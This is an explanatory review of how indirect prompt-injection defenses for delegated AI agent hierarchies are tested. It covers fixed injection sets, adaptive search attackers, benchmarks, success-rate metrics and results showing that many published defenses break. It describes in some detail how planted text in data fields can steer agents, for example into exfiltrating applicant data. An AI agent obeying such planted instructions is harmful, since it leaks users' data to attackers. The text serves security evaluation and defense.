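# Fixed injection sets and adaptive attackers in testing delegated AI agent systems

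## How delegated agent systems work and how injection tests score them

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email account. In a delegated agent system, or hierarchy, some agents give tasks to others and receive their results. The orchestrator is the agent that takes the user's request, divides it and delegates the parts. A subagent is an agent that receives its task from another agent. The design is spreading in business software. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) names Adobe, IBM, Microsoft and ServiceNow among the companies exploring it.

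Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, who can put instructions in it. Developers often test whether a system resists such instructions by running it against a fixed injection set, a list of attack texts written before the test and not changed in response to the system. Real attackers can revise their texts, and in a hierarchy they may also have to go through several agents to reach the one they are targeting. The value of a good score on a fixed set therefore depends on how messages travel through the hierarchy and on what the score measures.

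### One request, three agents

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a small hierarchy with an orchestrator (A₀), a database agent (A₁) that can run queries, and a notification agent (A₂) that can send email and post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. They write a hierarchy as a triple (A, H, T), where A is the set of agents, H the tree of parent-child links and T the tools. Here A = {A₀, A₁, A₂} and H = {(A₀, A₁), (A₀, A₂)}. Only A₁ has the query tool, and only A₂ has the two messaging tools. H has no link between A₁ and A₂, so anything that travels from the database into an email has to pass through the orchestrator.

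The user asks the system to summarize all job applicants' information and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The messages then run as follows.

| | Sender | Reader | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User | Orchestrator | The request |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Database agent | A task: retrieve the complete applicant information |
| 3 | Database agent | Query tool | A database query |
| 4 | Query tool | Database agent | The applicants' records |
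| 5 | Database agent | Orchestrator | The applicant information |
| 6 | Orchestrator | Notification agent | A task: send this summary to Julie on Slack, with the summary in the same message |
| 7 | Notification agent | Slack tool | Julie's name and the text for her |
| 8 | Notification agent | Orchestrator | Confirmation, which the orchestrator passes on to the user |

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their agents with a defense that keeps some of this text from the model that plans each agent's actions. The table shows what agents read without that defense.

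In the system that Naik and colleagues describe, an orchestrator connects a database agent to a notification agent. Only the orchestrator has information about both parts of the job, and neither subagent has any information that the other exists. Commercial products isolate subagents in much the same way. According to developer documentation from the AI company Anthropic, a subagent normally starts without the parent's conversation, and the parent passes it only the text of the task. Anthropic also says that only the subagent's final message returns to the parent, while the tool calls and results that led to it stay inside the subagent.

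The orchestrator never reads the applicants' records themselves, only the database agent's account of them. The notification agent reads a single message, which carries no provenance (a record of where a piece of text came from and whether that source is trusted). It therefore may not be able to tell that half of the message came from a database, or who could write to that database. Naik and colleagues see an advantage in this isolation, since a hijacked subagent lacks the context to do much damage elsewhere. But it also gives the notification agent little basis for judging an odd request.

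### Instructions hidden in data

An outsider may be able to get text into the database. Naik and colleagues suggest a customer whose complaint the company's software stores automatically, or a junior employee with permission to add entries; a job applicant filling in a form could do the same. If that person writes an instruction into one of the fields, they are attempting an indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads while doing its task. (In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system themselves.) The planted text is called the injected instruction. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the injected instruction was to send the applicant data to an outside email address.

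Neither the database agent nor the orchestrator can send email, so the attack works only if the injected instruction passes from the database agent to the orchestrator and then to the notification agent. A hop is one passage of a message from one agent to another, so this attack requires two hops. The database agent and the orchestrator are the intermediate agents, which the text must pass through before it reaches the agent that can do what the attacker wants.

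*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) traces a model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in a database record to the form in which it receives its input. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool result into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Only special markers, which show where each kind of message begins and ends, separate them. The model has no second channel for data, and it processes a sentence from the user and a sentence from a stranger's email with the same internal machinery.

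Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something harmless, such as a name. Programmers prevent this by ensuring that the database never treats such input as a command. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare language models with operating systems, which let a program do only what its privilege level allows. They argue that a language model without such levels runs every instruction as if it came from the core of the system.

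The same fix is hard to apply to language, because a sentence can be information in one context and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates this with a system whose developer has forbidden it to share project details outside the organization. Depending on the context, an email the system retrieves can be plain information or amount to a directive to share those details. An agent should also follow some instructions in retrieved text. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a user who asks a coding assistant for a new feature generally expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README files. A filter that removed every command from every tool result would prevent the assistant from doing so.

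### Who outranks whom

Developers have instead trained models to rank instructions by source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the system message (the application developer's standing instructions) above the user's messages, and the user's messages above tool output. In their method, a lower-ranked instruction is aligned if it fits the aims of the higher-ranked ones, as when a user asks a car dealer's chatbot to answer in Spanish. It is misaligned if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them.

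For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request with several parts across different ranks and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to give the answer it would have given had it never seen the lower-ranked text. A model that ignored all lower-ranked text would resist injections, but Wallace and colleagues point out that it would also be much worse at following instructions. It would ignore even a user's ordinary requests, since these rank below the developer's. For web pages and other tool output, however, they treated every instruction as misaligned.

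OpenAI's current scheme, in the version of October 2025, has five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root (rules that nobody can override), system, developer, user and guideline. Tool messages have no authority, and neither does quoted text, wherever it appears. An instruction in tool output counts only if somebody with authority has delegated some to it, as the coding user implicitly does with the README file. Training is supposed to instill this behavior, and no separate mechanism enforces it. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect this scheme.

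Delegation complicates the ranking because the same text can rank differently for different agents. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, an orchestrator acts as "operator and/or user" for its subagents, where an operator is the business or developer that deploys the model. Whatever the subagents return counts as a conversational input, like documents and search results, and the orchestrator should treat any instructions in it as information. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly define hierarchies in which each subagent treats its parent as its user and returns results as a tool would.

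In the example, the database agent's reply reaches the orchestrator with the lowest rank. The orchestrator summarizes the reply in a message to the notification agent, and that whole message arrives with the rank of a user's request, including any words that a stranger entered in the database. The notification agent can hardly treat the orchestrator's message as untrusted, since that message is its only source for its task.

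Part of the problem is that each message gets a single rank. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a few fixed labels are too coarse for agents that take instructions from many sources, including other agents, because all instructions under one label rank equally. They propose tagging each instruction with its own privilege value, so that one message can contain instructions of different rank. The software that runs the agent would set each value according to the instruction's source. This requires the software to still know the source, but after an orchestrator has rewritten ten records into one paragraph, the text may have no clear boundaries between sources.

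OpenAI's rules partly address this. They give quoted text no authority, even inside a user's message, and say the model should make its best effort to infer where untrusted text starts and stops if someone has pasted it in without marking it. An orchestrator that put the summary in quotation marks or a structured data format would help the notification agent identify the untrusted text. In the experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, however, the orchestrator's program inserted the summary directly into the sentence that gave the task.

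### Building a test case

Two benchmarks from 2024 set the pattern for testing agents against indirect injection. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the fuller of the two, has four simulated environments (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking), each with working tools and a store of invented emails, files or transactions. A test case combines a user task with an attacker's goal, called an injection task. The attack text goes into placeholders where a third party could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task lists the tool calls needed to complete it, so that the attack text can be placed where the agent will come across it.

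A short program compares the state of the environment before and after the run to decide whether the agent completed the user's task. A second check does the same for the attacker's goal. Other benchmarks had used a language model as the judge, but Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because they reasoned that an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

Applied to the three agents, a case would look like this:

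- **User task:** send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack.
- **Attacker's goal:** get the applicant data to an outside email address.
- **Place of injection:** a text field in one applicant's record.
- **Automatic check:** whether an email with the data has gone to that address and, separately, whether Julie has her summary.

AgentDojo pairs every user task in an environment with every injection task in that environment. The office work environment, for example, has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, which makes 240 cases. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 cases in total, and Hofer and colleagues put the current number of combinations at over 900.

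*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler construction. It combines each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, which makes 1,054 cases. Each request comes with a ready-made tool response, and the attacker's instruction is inserted in a field that an attacker could control. In a doctor's online reviews, for example, that field is the text of a review, not the reviewer's name or the star rating. The test begins in the middle of the task. It assumes the agent has already made the right tool call, gives it the response containing the attacker's instruction and checks what it calls next. The attack succeeds if the agent's next step is to use the harmful tool. Data theft takes two steps, because the agent must fetch the private data and then send it to the attacker. GPT-4 makes up the data that the first step returns.

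Both benchmarks test one agent at a time. The agent that reads the injected text also holds the tools the attacker needs, and no other agent rewrites the text before that agent reads it. Peters-Gill and colleagues have since extended AgentDojo to hierarchies of agents as MultiAgentDojo.

### Three numbers

AgentDojo reports three measures.

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.
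- **Utility without attack**, which Debenedetti and colleagues call benign utility, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task despite the injection, with no side effects that serve the attacker.

The attack success rate and utility under attack are shares of the test cases (629 in the original version), while utility without attack is a share of the 97 user tasks. If Julie receives her summary and the attacker also receives the data, the case counts as a success for the attacker and a failure for utility under attack. If the agent notices the injection and drops the whole job, the attacker misses the goal, but the case still counts as a failure for utility under attack because Julie has no summary. This matters when stopping the work would be enough for the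 attacker.

An agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, the best possible score, because it never sends the attacker's email. It also never sends Julie anything, so both utility figures are zero too. An agent that cannot use an email tool can also get a low ASR, because it fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. An ASR therefore means little without the two utility figures.

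ASR can also depend on how the tester counts. Weaker models sometimes produce output that makes no sense as a next step, so Zhan and colleagues distinguish ASR-all, the share of all outputs that are successful attacks, from ASR-valid, the share among usable outputs only. If 12 attacks succeed in 100 cases and 40 of the outputs are unusable, ASR-all is 12% and ASR-valid is 12 out of 60, or 20%. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes try several attack texts on the same case and count it as a success if any of them works, which makes the ASR at least as high as that of the best single text.

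## What a fixed injection set measures and what an adaptive attacker measures

Researchers use "attack success rate" (ASR) for two different measures. Testers can average over attack texts to measure how often a given text works, or they can count a case as broken if any of several texts works, which measures how many cases an attacker can break. The two results can differ widely for the same system.

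### Two quantities with one name

Let p(x, t) be the probability that text x achieves the attacker's goal in test case t. It is a probability because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. A test with a fixed injection set estimates

F = the average of p(x, t) over all texts x in the set and all cases t.

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for programs that detect injections. Its attacker draws texts from a fixed distribution, gets no feedback from the detector and never adapts.

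In an adaptive test, a search tries up to B texts on each case and can choose later texts in light of earlier results. B is the query budget, the number of tries against the defended system that the attacker is allowed. The test estimates

A(B) = the share of cases in which the search finds a working text within B tries.

F depends on the system and the list of texts, while A(B) depends on the system, the search and the budget. A(B) can therefore rise when somebody writes a better search, even if the system stays the same.

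Suppose there are ten cases and three texts, and each text either always or never works in a given case. The first text works in three cases, the second in two others, and the third in one case where neither of the first two works. F is 6 successes out of 30 combinations, or 20%. An attacker who can try all three texts in every case breaks 6 of the 10 cases, or 60%. An attacker who must use the same text in all ten cases breaks at most 3, or 30%.

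Some tests try to measure this last figure. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who plants one text, such as a hotel review, that many agents will read while working on different tasks. The attacker can count successes (payments that arrive, for example) but not failures, so the search looks for the text that works in the most cases. No single text can break more cases than the best text for each case would, so this score tends to be lower than A(B), even if the searches are equally good.

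A fixed set can also produce a score that resembles A(B). *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses seven fixed templates on each of 130 cases and counts a case as broken if at least one template works. Nobody changes a template in response to the system, but the attacker effectively has seven tries per case. The average success rate over the same 910 trials could be anywhere from one seventh of the reported figure to the full figure.

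### A search can do worse than a list

An adaptive test is guaranteed to score at least as high as a fixed set only if its search also tries the fixed texts. The search in *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) starts each AgentDojo case with the benchmark's standard template and tries rewrites only if the template fails, so within a run it cannot score below the template. Against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters anyone can download), the template alone succeeded in 10.4% of 949 cases. Trying up to 600 rewrites of the template raised this to 68.2%.

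A search that starts from scratch can score lower than the fixed texts. If a good template breaks 10 cases out of 100, a search that gets three tries and writes poor texts might break only 6. When Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoDojo's search against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, the search broke 4 of 57 cases, the same number the template had broken in one try. A low adaptive score can mean that the system is robust or that the search is weak. Reporting the fixed texts' score on the same cases at least exposes the weakest searches.

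### What repetition alone achieves

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes k = 150 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^150, or about 78%.

Comparing scores from attacks with different budgets is therefore misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks, attacks in which users try to get prohibited content from a model. One method scored 89% with 392 sampled responses per request, and the other scored 31% with one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

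Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its responses more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model, though with a different judge. An adaptive attack should have to beat plain repetition before anyone credits its success to adaptation.

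Real tries are not independent and p varies between cases, so the formula's result can be too high or too low. If p is 2% in half the cases and zero in the other half, the average is still 1%, but 150 tries break only about 48% of cases, and no number of tries can break more than half. Tries also resemble one another. In the search by Damianakis and Psounis that rewrote the standard template, 99% of the successful texts still used one of the template's techniques. If a model is immune to those techniques, the hundredth rewrite has little more chance than the first. But a search that learns from its failures can raise p as it goes. So nobody can calculate a system's resistance to 150 tries from its resistance to one.

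### Four meanings of "adaptive"

An attack may be called adaptive because the attacker knows the defense, gets feedback, has many tries or uses a sophisticated search. A test can have any of these properties without the others.

Knowledge of the defense can help even an attacker who already has a good search. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defense that runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. MELON flags any tool call that appears in both runs, on the grounds that it came from the data. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about the defense and in 95% with full knowledge of it. Studies also differ in whether the attacker knows the user's task. Damianakis and Psounis give their attacker the exact task, which real attackers rarely have, while Ma and colleagues withhold it.

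Feedback ranges from none to the model's internal calculations. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the weights, attackers who see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, and attackers who see only the final output. An experiment in *CoER* (2026) held the budget at three tries to isolate the effect of feedback. A trained attacker succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases when it could see what had happened on earlier tries, and in 29.57% when it could not. This attacker may have learned in training to rely on feedback, so the gap could be smaller for an attacker trained without it.

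Attackers' budgets vary widely, and the number of tries is a poor measure for comparing them. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the attacker has up to 64 tries per task. Damianakis and Psounis allow up to 601, but found that one try by PIMiner, a competing attacker, used about 24 times as much computing as one try by their own. Counting tries also leaves out any training done beforehand. Climbing the Hill, an attacker model that its developers had already trained, broke 42.6% of the AgentDojo cases on its first try. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that this training took at least 78 hours on a graphics processor. When they gave every attacker the same total computing, including training, Climbing the Hill had only 41 tries per case but still broke the most cases, 84.1%.

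The following tests all count as adaptive. Two come from *AttriGuard* (2026) and *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents with several defenses at once.

| Test | Knowledge of the defense | Feedback | Budget | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | General types of defense only | Number of successes | Small, for one text across many cases | Language model |
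| *AttriGuard* | Description of the defense | Blocked tool calls and, where available, signals from the defense | 200 per case | Genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines texts |
| Chen and colleagues (*DefenseComposer*) | All defenses and their order | Whether the text was filtered, whether the user's task continued, and which tools the agent called | 5 per task | Automated revision |
| Damianakis and Psounis | None | Success or failure, and a record of the agent's visible actions | Up to 601 per case | Language model |

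### Families of search

Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks as a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores them, selects the best and updates how it produces new ones. Families of attacks differ mainly in the proposal and update steps.

Gradient-based methods need the model's weights to calculate which changes to the tokens of the attack text would make a chosen response more likely. They try some of those changes and keep the best, which often leaves strings of gibberish around the attacker's instruction. Gradients are the most detailed feedback an attacker can have, but they have not produced the strongest attacks on agents, so a test can give the attacker complete access to the model and still be weak. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues reached a success rate of at most 24.1% with a gradient method, compared with 45.2% for a search guided by a language model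 that saw only the agent's replies and tool calls. In two of the four AgentDojo environments, the gradient attack did no worse when they replaced the gradient's suggestions with random tokens (about 33%, against 25% with gradients).

In reinforcement learning, the tester trains a model to write attack texts by rewarding it for successes. Against a robust agent, nearly every early text fails, so there is almost nothing to reward. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) had a second model compare each text with the best one so far and judge which was more likely to succeed, so that even a failed text could earn some reward. On AgentDojo's banking cases, with up to 260 tries each, the full method succeeded in 36.57% of cases against GPT-5-nano. The figure was 25.00% without the comparisons, 19.44% without the training, and 17.36% without either. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano,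 all four versions scored at least 88%, so testing on an easy target shows little about the quality of a search.

In searches guided by a language model, a general-purpose model reads the record of failed attempts and writes the next one. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels each attempt as successful, partly successful, detected or ignored, and gives the attacking model the label with an explanation. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 32.9% with the benchmark's own texts to 47.8%. But against GLM-5.1, the search did not raise the rate in the office work and travel environments, where it stayed at 2.1% and 1.3%.

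Damianakis and Psounis show that such a search can be designed for different aims. One version of AutoPI repeatedly rewrites the standard template. Another works through a catalog of 132 ways to construct an injection and then refines the failures. With 529 tries per case against Qwen3.6-35B, rewriting broke 67.0% of cases and the catalog search broke 42.9%. But the catalog search's successes covered 31 of the catalog's 34 broader techniques, while those from rewriting covered only 20. A developer who wants to know which kinds of injection get through would therefore learn more from the catalog search, despite its lower ASR.

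The last family is human red-teaming, in which people attack the system by hand. Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke all of a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, while an automated search broke 69% of it. This compares a crowd's combined efforts with one program, so it does not show that a typical person attacks better than the program.

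### Hard cases for the definition

A transfer attack is an attack found against one system and replayed unchanged on another. The attack was adapted to the first system, so the second faces only a fixed text. The result depends heavily on how similar the two systems are. Hofer and colleagues took gradient-based attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B and replayed them on other models. The attacks succeeded 25% to 36% of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The attacks that Chen, Zhang and Tramèr developed on GPT-5-nano also transferred unevenly. With the attacker's goal held constant, they succeeded in 45.0% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even if transfer attacks fail, an attacker who can query the target directly may still succeed.

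A template written for one defense is adaptive in that its author uses knowledge of the defense, but the author gets no feedback from it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) calls this kind of attacker "static". The attacker may know every technical detail of the defense except secret credentials, but must write the text before the agent starts work and cannot query it. Such a template is a real test of the defense it was written for, but against any other defense it is just another fixed text. Templates can depend just as closely on their setting. When Damianakis and Psounis moved AgentDojo's standard template to another benchmark, it succeeded in none of the 41 scenarios.

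Human competitions cause the most confusion because their winning attacks are often reused. The competition itself is an adaptive test, since people revise their attacks against live systems. When a company later replays the winning attacks on a new model, it is using a fixed injection set. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from one such competition, the IPI Arena, succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They take this as a sign that human red-teaming is close to saturation. But the figure comes from replayed attacks, so it doesn't measure how well people would do if they wrote new attacks against those models. Chen, Chen and colleagues used strategies from the same competition as starting points for their search, which makes their test adaptive.

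### Sixteen attackers and Gemini 4 Argon

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran one of the most demanding automated tests so far. They generated 100 scenarios, each with tools from two unrelated areas. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the agent also has tools for tracking health. The attacker can insert text into the result of the last tool call that the user's task requires, and tries to make the agent record a particular set of vital signs. The attack succeeds only if the agent's next step is to call the right tool with essentially the right values.

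The attacker's goals are harmless by design. A model might refuse to send private data to a stranger because it recognizes theft, even if it would otherwise obey instructions in tool results. A harmless goal removes that reason to refuse, so the test comes closer to measuring whether the model separates instructions from data. The results therefore don't estimate how often an attacker could cause harm.

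The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each agent can test up to 20 texts, so the group can make at most 320 queries per scenario. The agents can see the best texts found so far and exchange notes. Each team starts with a suggested strategy from a database that Kurakin and colleagues filled beforehand by attacking an older Gemini model. The search stops when any agent succeeds. The Gemini targets ran without the external filters that normally protect them, so the results apply to the models and not to Google's products.

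The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker, a group of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target | After 150 queries | After up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
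| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When the attacking agents ran on any of the three Flash models instead, Argon resisted in 100% of scenarios at 150 queries. A developer who tested only with those attackers could have reported a perfect score. The result varied slightly between runs, though, and Argon resisted 99.1% in another set with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker.

Argon's decline from 87% to 66% was also steeper than repetition alone would explain. If every query had the same small chance of success in every scenario, 13 broken scenarios at 150 queries would imply about 26 at 320, and fewer if some scenarios were harder to break than others. In fact, 34 were broken. The agents may have been learning as they went, though with only 100 scenarios some of the gap could be chance.

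The attackers did better when they could read the target's reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker and 150 queries, visible reasoning reduced Argon's resistance from 100% to 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 73% to 61%. The effect on each of the two older models was only two points. A developer who tests with the reasoning hidden is therefore assuming that real attackers will not see it either.

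Letting the attackers remember successful strategies mattered even more. In the main experiments, the strategy database stayed the same. Kurakin and colleagues also tried starting with an empty database and adding each successful strategy for the attackers to use on later scenarios. This cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to Argon's attacks to 5%, compared with 35% when the database stayed empty. The scenarios were then no longer independent trials, since success in one made success in the next more likely. They did not report this comparison with Argon as the target, so this attacker might be able to push Argon's resistance below 66%.

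### Where automated search falls short

Hofer and colleagues had much less success against GPT-5, one of the strongest models at the time. In their search, an attacking model writes several variations of a text, a judge model scores the agent's responses, and only the most promising variations continue to the next round. They ran four searches on 80 AgentDojo cases and tried each resulting text six times. With GPT-5 as the attacker, the average success rate was 4.5% for texts written for a single case and 4.7% for texts meant to work in many cases.

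These averages are close to F because they measure how reliably the finished texts work. The tailored texts broke about 14% of cases at least once, and the general ones broke 30%. GPT-5 looks far less secure by this measure, even though the attacks and runs are the same. Kurakin and colleagues report only whether an attack ever succeeded, so the 30% is more comparable to their results.

Some attacks failed because GPT-5 often asked the user for more details instead of acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaves similarly. In *Render Before Reading*, attacks on it had an ASR of zero under the default instructions, and the researchers then told it not to ask for clarification. Asking for clarification protects the system if a careful user answers, but a developer who turns it off for convenience also loses the low ASR.

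Other failures were due to the attacker. Models trained to be safe sometimes refuse to write injections, and some of the texts they produced warned the target that it was under attack. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the unsuccessful searches ended in an empty text or a refusal. Hofer and colleagues reduced this share to 23% by presenting the work as a defensive security assessment and changing the scoring. Only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that the judge scored as successful had actually worked, so the search often pursued texts that did not work. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised the success rate of the general texts against GPT-5 from 0.4% to 4.7%, which shows that much of the target's apparent robustness was due to the weakness of the first attacker.

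The attackers in the Google DeepMind study had several advantages besides newer models. A program checked the tool call exactly, so the attackers never got wrong feedback from a judge. The goals gave neither the attacker nor the target much reason to refuse, and an attack succeeded if the target took a single wrong step. The same team also tried a version of its attacker on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, where the goals are harmful. GLM-5.3 was the attacking model, and the target was Gemini 3.6 Flash with its external defenses. An open-source attacker from the Prompt Siren toolkit broke 2 of the 80 scenarios, and the team's own attacker broke 6 with 25 queries. The same attacking model had broken almost 90% of scenarios against the same target when the goals were harmless, the attacker had 150 queries, and the target had no external defenses. Since the goals, the defenses and the number of queries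 all changed, the two results do not show which of them protected the target.

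## The evidence that fixed sets overstate robustness

The argument against relying on fixed injection sets has two premises: developers design and choose defenses using attack texts they already know, and attackers can write new texts with little effort. If both are true, a defense that stops the known texts may fail against texts an attacker writes after studying or probing it.

Most of this evidence comes from tests on single agents. The results apply to the defenses that individual agents in a hierarchy might use, but they don't show how well an attack works when it has to pass through other agents first.

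### Defenses built around known attacks

Many defenses learn directly from examples. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors, which are programs that screen text for attacks. Three are small language models that their developers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The design of the fourth is secret.

Other developers retrain the agent's own model. Damianakis and Psounis note that one such defense, SecAlign, was trained on only two simple types of attack. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a similar defense on InjecAgent cases that their agent had already resisted, and tested it on the same benchmark. The defense reduced the ASR from 56% to 12% for an agent based on the small model Vicuna-7B.

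The benchmarks on which developers usually test defenses also cover only two to four of the six broad classes of technique in the catalog that Damianakis and Psounis use. Training a model against some kinds of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis cite a case at Anthropic, where training a model to recognize injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted.

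A developer can also fit a defense to a benchmark without training on it, by trying several versions and publishing the one with the lowest ASR. Sometimes a low ASR is due to the model rather than the defense. Ma and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard template against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense, and the template succeeded in only 0.3% of cases, so almost any defense tested that way on that model would appear to work very well.

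### The cost of a new attack text

The search by Ma and colleagues needs only six rounds of revision by a general-purpose model. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one try with their own attacker takes about 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor, so even 529 tries on a case take about five minutes. The texts that succeeded in their catalog search were also short, with a median length of 31 words.

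Attackers can also spread the effort of developing an attack over many targets. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed the successful attacks from the first IPI Arena competition and found a group of 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Hofer and colleagues likewise found that texts optimized on one set of tasks often worked on other tasks.

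Attacks that Hofer and colleagues developed on small open-weight models rarely worked on GPT-5, so an attacker may need to test on the target itself, and getting that access can be harder than writing the text. Each failed attempt against a real system also gives its operator a chance to notice the attacker.

### Attacks tailored to published defenses

Zhan, Fang and colleagues tested eight defenses on 100 InjecAgent cases, using one agent based on Vicuna-7B and another on a small Llama 3 model. They left out two defenses for the Llama agent because its format already separated tool results from the rest of the input. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, including the models' weights, and used a gradient-based search adapted to each defense. Against a detector, for example, the attacker searched for text that would make the agent call the attacker's tool and make the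 detector classify the text as harmless.

Every defense failed in more than half the cases. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks on each agent, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

Part of the increase in ASR arose because the adaptive attacks added optimized strings, which made them stronger in general, whatever the defense. The original attacks were plain instructions, which succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent even when it had no defense. Two of the defenses allow a fairer comparison because they are designed to disrupt such strings. One rejects text that a language model finds improbable, and the other paraphrases the text before the agent reads it. Strings optimized without regard to these defenses succeeded in 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the defense and the agent, while strings optimized against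 them succeeded in 54% to 79%.

The models were small, and real attackers rarely have the weights of the system they attack. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defense alone, so their results don't show how well a combination would work.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses against a wider range of attacks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. Two of the twelve, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, so they are less relevant to agents that read text from strangers.

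| Defense | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted text and data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to keep instructions and data apart | 100% |
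| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the data stops a model from repeating a secret | Above 80% (accuracy on the attacker's task) |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with and without the user's request | 95% with knowledge of the defense |

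On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the reported attack success rate had been 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The table's rows are not comparable with one another because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defense's original benchmark. For StruQ, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a set phrase, which is much easier than getting it to make a sequence of correct tool calls.

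Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defense could be broken at all. Their results therefore rule out strong claims of robustness but are little help in estimating the resources an attack needs. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defense, as a determined attacker would.

### Smaller budgets and less information

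Ma and colleagues gave their attacker much less information. It had no access to the model or the defense and did not know the user's exact request. They tested ten defenses on five models and compared their search with AgentDojo's standard template.

On GPT-4o-mini, the ASR against PIGuard rose from zero with the template to 28.0% with the search. It rose from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter, and from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI's detector. The increase against PIGuard was much smaller on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the same search raised the ASR from zero to 4.6%.

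For some weak defenses, the search scored lower than the template. Ma and colleagues require the final text to differ from every text the search started with, which makes their adaptive scores conservative.

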